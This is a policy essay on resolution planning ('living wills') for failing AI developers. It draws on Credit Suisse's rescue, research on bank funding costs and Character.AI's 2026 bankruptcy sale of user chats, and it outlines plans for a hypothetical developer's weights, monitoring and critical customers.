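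BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) quotes the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, as saying that winding up a global bank was legally possible but would cause considerable economic damage. The Financial Stability Board (2023) concluded that the international rules had given the Swiss an "executable alternative". FINMA adds that the threat of restructuring gave the bank a strong incentive to agree to a deal. That is plausible, although both bodies were judging a system they had helped to build. A plan is less useful than its ratings suggest if the authorities dare not use it in the worst case.

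FINMA's fallback is more troubling for foreign countries. If the restructuring had failed, FINMA would have tried to keep the Swiss company running and left the rest of the group to liquidators. A home regulator will naturally plan this way. If Washington ever writes a plan for Larkfield, Europe should expect something similar, which is a reason for Europe to have its own plan.

FINMA has since changed its approach to recovery plans, the separate plans in which a bank explains how it would save itself. It found that Credit Suisse had been too optimistic about its own, and now pays more attention to how long each measure would take. It also suspended its yearly approval of UBS's plans because absorbing Credit Suisse had created new obstacles, according to FX News Group's *UBS’s recovery and emergency plans to be revised*.

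### What investors made of living wills

A living will is supposed to make it believable that the government will let a bank fail. If it works, investors should charge big banks more for funding. Cetorelli and Traina (2018) tested this in *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*, a New York Fed study, using a method called synthetic control. They compared banks that had to write living wills with a weighted mix of banks that did not, chosen to track the first group closely before the rule. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect.

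Cetorelli and Traina found that living wills raised a bank's cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points a year, or about a tenth of its total funding costs. A bank with €100 billion of funding would pay an extra €220 million a year. The effect was larger for banks that had posed more systemic risk in 2011, as one would expect if investors had been counting on a rescue. The increase came mainly from shareholders, while depositors charged no more than before. Cetorelli and Traina estimate that living wills cut the hidden subsidy to big banks by $42 billion a year.

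The biggest banks faced other new rules in the same years, including higher capital requirements, so living wills may not explain the whole effect. Investors who had stopped expecting rescues would have been only partly right about Credit Suisse in 2023, when the state stepped in but holders of CHF 16 billion of the bank's riskiest bonds lost everything.

The result matters for AI developers only if investors expect governments to rescue them. No government rescued Character.AI. Investors might expect a rescue for a developer whose models ran half of Europe's hospitals, and a credible plan would then make its funding slightly more expensive. It would be reasonable for taxpayers to ask the developer to bear that cost.

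### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell or license nearly everything "free and clear" of claims, so that a buyer would not inherit its old debts. The app had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

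The auction took place on 1 December, 50 days after the filing. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million in cash. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the bidder was one day old when Character.AI chose it, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's backer confidential.

*Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) lists the objections of 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states and the District of Columbia. They objected that the sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, and that some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm. The buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy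 or honour requests to delete data, and could have resold the data. They also complained that bidders had learned things about the company's safety failures that the court had not, and that the only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer.

That last complaint has the most to do with safety, because the people who knew how the characters behaved with vulnerable users, and how to stop the worst behavior, were not part of the deal. The states argued that nobody could lawfully transfer the platform without the safeguards that their consumer and chatbot laws require. They had asked for nine conditions well before this, but the draft sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

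They also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, explains that deleting chats may not remove what a model has learned from them. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models before, including some that a weight-loss company had built with data from children under 13. But a judge can order this only if somebody can tell which data went into which model. Character.AI told the bidder that it had records showing this.

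Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app and ongoing business with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney paid another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund, owns the buyer, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the app will keep running and the buyer will receive adults' chats but no data from under-18s. The judge was due to consider the deal on 7 and 8 December.

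The sale went better than it might have, and the objection may well be why the children's data was excluded. But people were still settling basic questions in public as the auction approached. The notice appointing a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court, came 13 days before the auction. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the ombudsman's remit covers AI assets and the running of the platform, so the court had at least recognized that the sale involved more than a customer list.

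Character.AI is a low-stakes case because its models were no use for breaking into power stations and no hospital relied on them. If a developer with more capable models went bankrupt, the same questions would arise about far more dangerous assets.

### A living will for Larkfield

Existing safety rules address part of this problem. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and how California and New York make them publish safety frameworks. The paper compares such policies to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. A living will is more like a fire escape because it plans for what happens when a developer fails.

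In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' policies rely too readily on prevention working. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and operators of essential services would file "if-then" plans for specific emergencies. Officials could compare the plans and find the gaps before a crisis. His scenarios are mostly accidents and misuse, but the same format would suit a developer's bankruptcy.

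A plan for an AI developer's failure needs to cover both keeping its model running and shutting it down immediately. If Larkfield fails, the authorities may want its model to stay on because hospitals need it, or to be shut down at once because it is dangerous. Bank plans don't have this complication, because the authorities nearly always want a failed bank's critical functions to continue.

| | If Larkfield runs out of money | If a regulator finds the model dangerous |
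|---|---|---|
| Weights of public models | Sell to an approved buyer, with the filters and safety staff | Keep one locked copy for investigators and delete the rest |
| Weights of unreleased models | Sell only to a buyer with equally good security, or delete | The same locked copy, if the danger extends to them |
| Monitoring | Run it until the last customer has left | Run it until the last server is off |
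| Customers' data | Return it, then delete it | Keep what investigators need, then delete it |
| Test results, incident reports and records of training data | Copy them to the regulator | Copy them to the regulator |

#### Weights and keys

The plan should list every copy of the weights, its location and who can unlock it. In a bankruptcy the weights may be the most valuable thing Larkfield owns, and whoever runs the company will be under pressure to get a good price for its creditors. Suppose one bidder offers €900 million and wants no safety staff, while another offers €600 million and would take the whole team. Choosing the second would cost the creditors €300 million. American courts can weigh more than price (Character.AI's notice uses the phrase "higher or otherwise better offers"), but a law restricting who may own such a model would be much safer.

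A private contract is a weaker tool. Larkfield could agree to hand its weights to a trustee if it goes bankrupt, but American bankruptcy law generally disregards clauses that take away a company's property because it has failed. Something other than the failure itself, such as a regulator's order, would have to trigger the handover.

#### Monitoring

Larkfield's filters need their own chips and people to read the alerts. A company short of cash might be tempted to switch the filters off first, because customers would hardly notice. The specialists would also be the first to leave, since every rival would want them.

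A rota of 20 specialists, each paid $1 million a year, would cost about $5 million for 90 days, or $10 million if their pay were doubled to persuade them to stay. Running the European service for the same 90 days would cost €180 million. The plan should set the $10 million aside where the company's other creditors can't reach it.

#### Hospitals and utilities

Larkfield would need to know which customers could not cope without it. Many buy through a software company or a cloud reseller, so Larkfield may not know who they are. The hospital in Lyon might sort emergency referrals with a program that runs on Larkfield's model and not know it.

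Changing models is slow because the replacement behaves differently. Suppose the hospital needs six weeks to test a new model on old referrals. A 90-day closure gives it enough time if it is told in the first month. An overnight halt like Anthropic's in June would leave no time for testing, and if Larkfield were closing, the hospital could not fall back on an older Larkfield model. For critical users such as the hospital, the plan would have to require either a second supplier whose model they have already tested or staff who can sort referrals by hand for six weeks.

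Rivals may also lack the capacity to take on a failed developer's customers. If Larkfield's European customers use 10,000 chips and its rivals have 4,000 to spare, most customers can't move at once, however well they have prepared. But Larkfield's chips become free as customers leave. If Larkfield rents the chips, its lease could let the data centre transfer them to the rivals week by week, so that more customers can move.

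#### Deleting and escrow

Escrow means giving something to a third party, who releases it on agreed conditions. Software customers have long used it to get source code if their supplier disappears. Putting model weights in escrow creates another copy that could be stolen, so it makes more sense for an older public model than for the newest one.

Under American bankruptcy law, a licensee of a trade secret, which model weights probably are, can generally keep using it after the owner goes bankrupt, as long as the licensee keeps paying. The owner can stop supplying updates, though. An escrow copy of the weights could therefore give a hospital time to switch to another model, but it wouldn't be safe to use for years.

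A regulator overseeing deletion would want proof that the backups are gone too, including those on resellers' machines. Character.AI's case also suggests writing the rules for personal data early, because a bankrupt company has a strong incentive to claim that its privacy policy was ambiguous.

#### Practice

A plan that looks sound on paper might still fail when it is needed. Larkfield could test its plan on a quiet Sunday by switching a few willing customers to their second supplier and recording how long the switch took and what broke. The AI Office would have to read the plan and watch the drill, and its safety staff is small, so it should probably start with one or two developers.

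### Whether the plan needs subsidiaries

Most of this draft could work without a European subsidiary. Larkfield, Inc. could file the plan itself under a law like the AI Act, put the money in a European bank and sign the contracts with hospitals and data centres. Character.AI was a single company when it sold its platform to one buyer and a technology licence to another. Banks need their elaborate maps partly because they have so many subsidiaries. Credit Suisse, for example, had more than 1,100 companies in its group at the end of 2022.

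A regional subsidiary is useful when governments disagree about what should happen to a failed developer. If Larkfield, Inc. went bankrupt, a Delaware court would decide who got the model weights, and it might give little consideration to European interests. If Larkfield Ireland were a separate, solvent company, an Irish court or a European authority could keep it open or sell it on its own timetable. The Bank of England had this option with Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary, but German and Canadian officials did not, because the bank had only branches in their countries.

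When HSBC bought Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary for £1, it acquired loans and deposits that the subsidiary held. Larkfield Ireland today would have customer contracts but no model, so nobody would pay even £1 for it. With a lasting licence to the weights, the keys and enough engineers, it could serve Europe for a few months while customers moved to other providers. But a living will written in Dublin couldn't protect it from an American order against using the weights.

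The regulator could sensibly start by asking every large developer for its failure or shutdown plan. If the plan for Europe depended on a court or parent company that Europeans had no reason to trust, the regulator would know which licence, keys and sum of money it needed in Dublin, and could ask for them.
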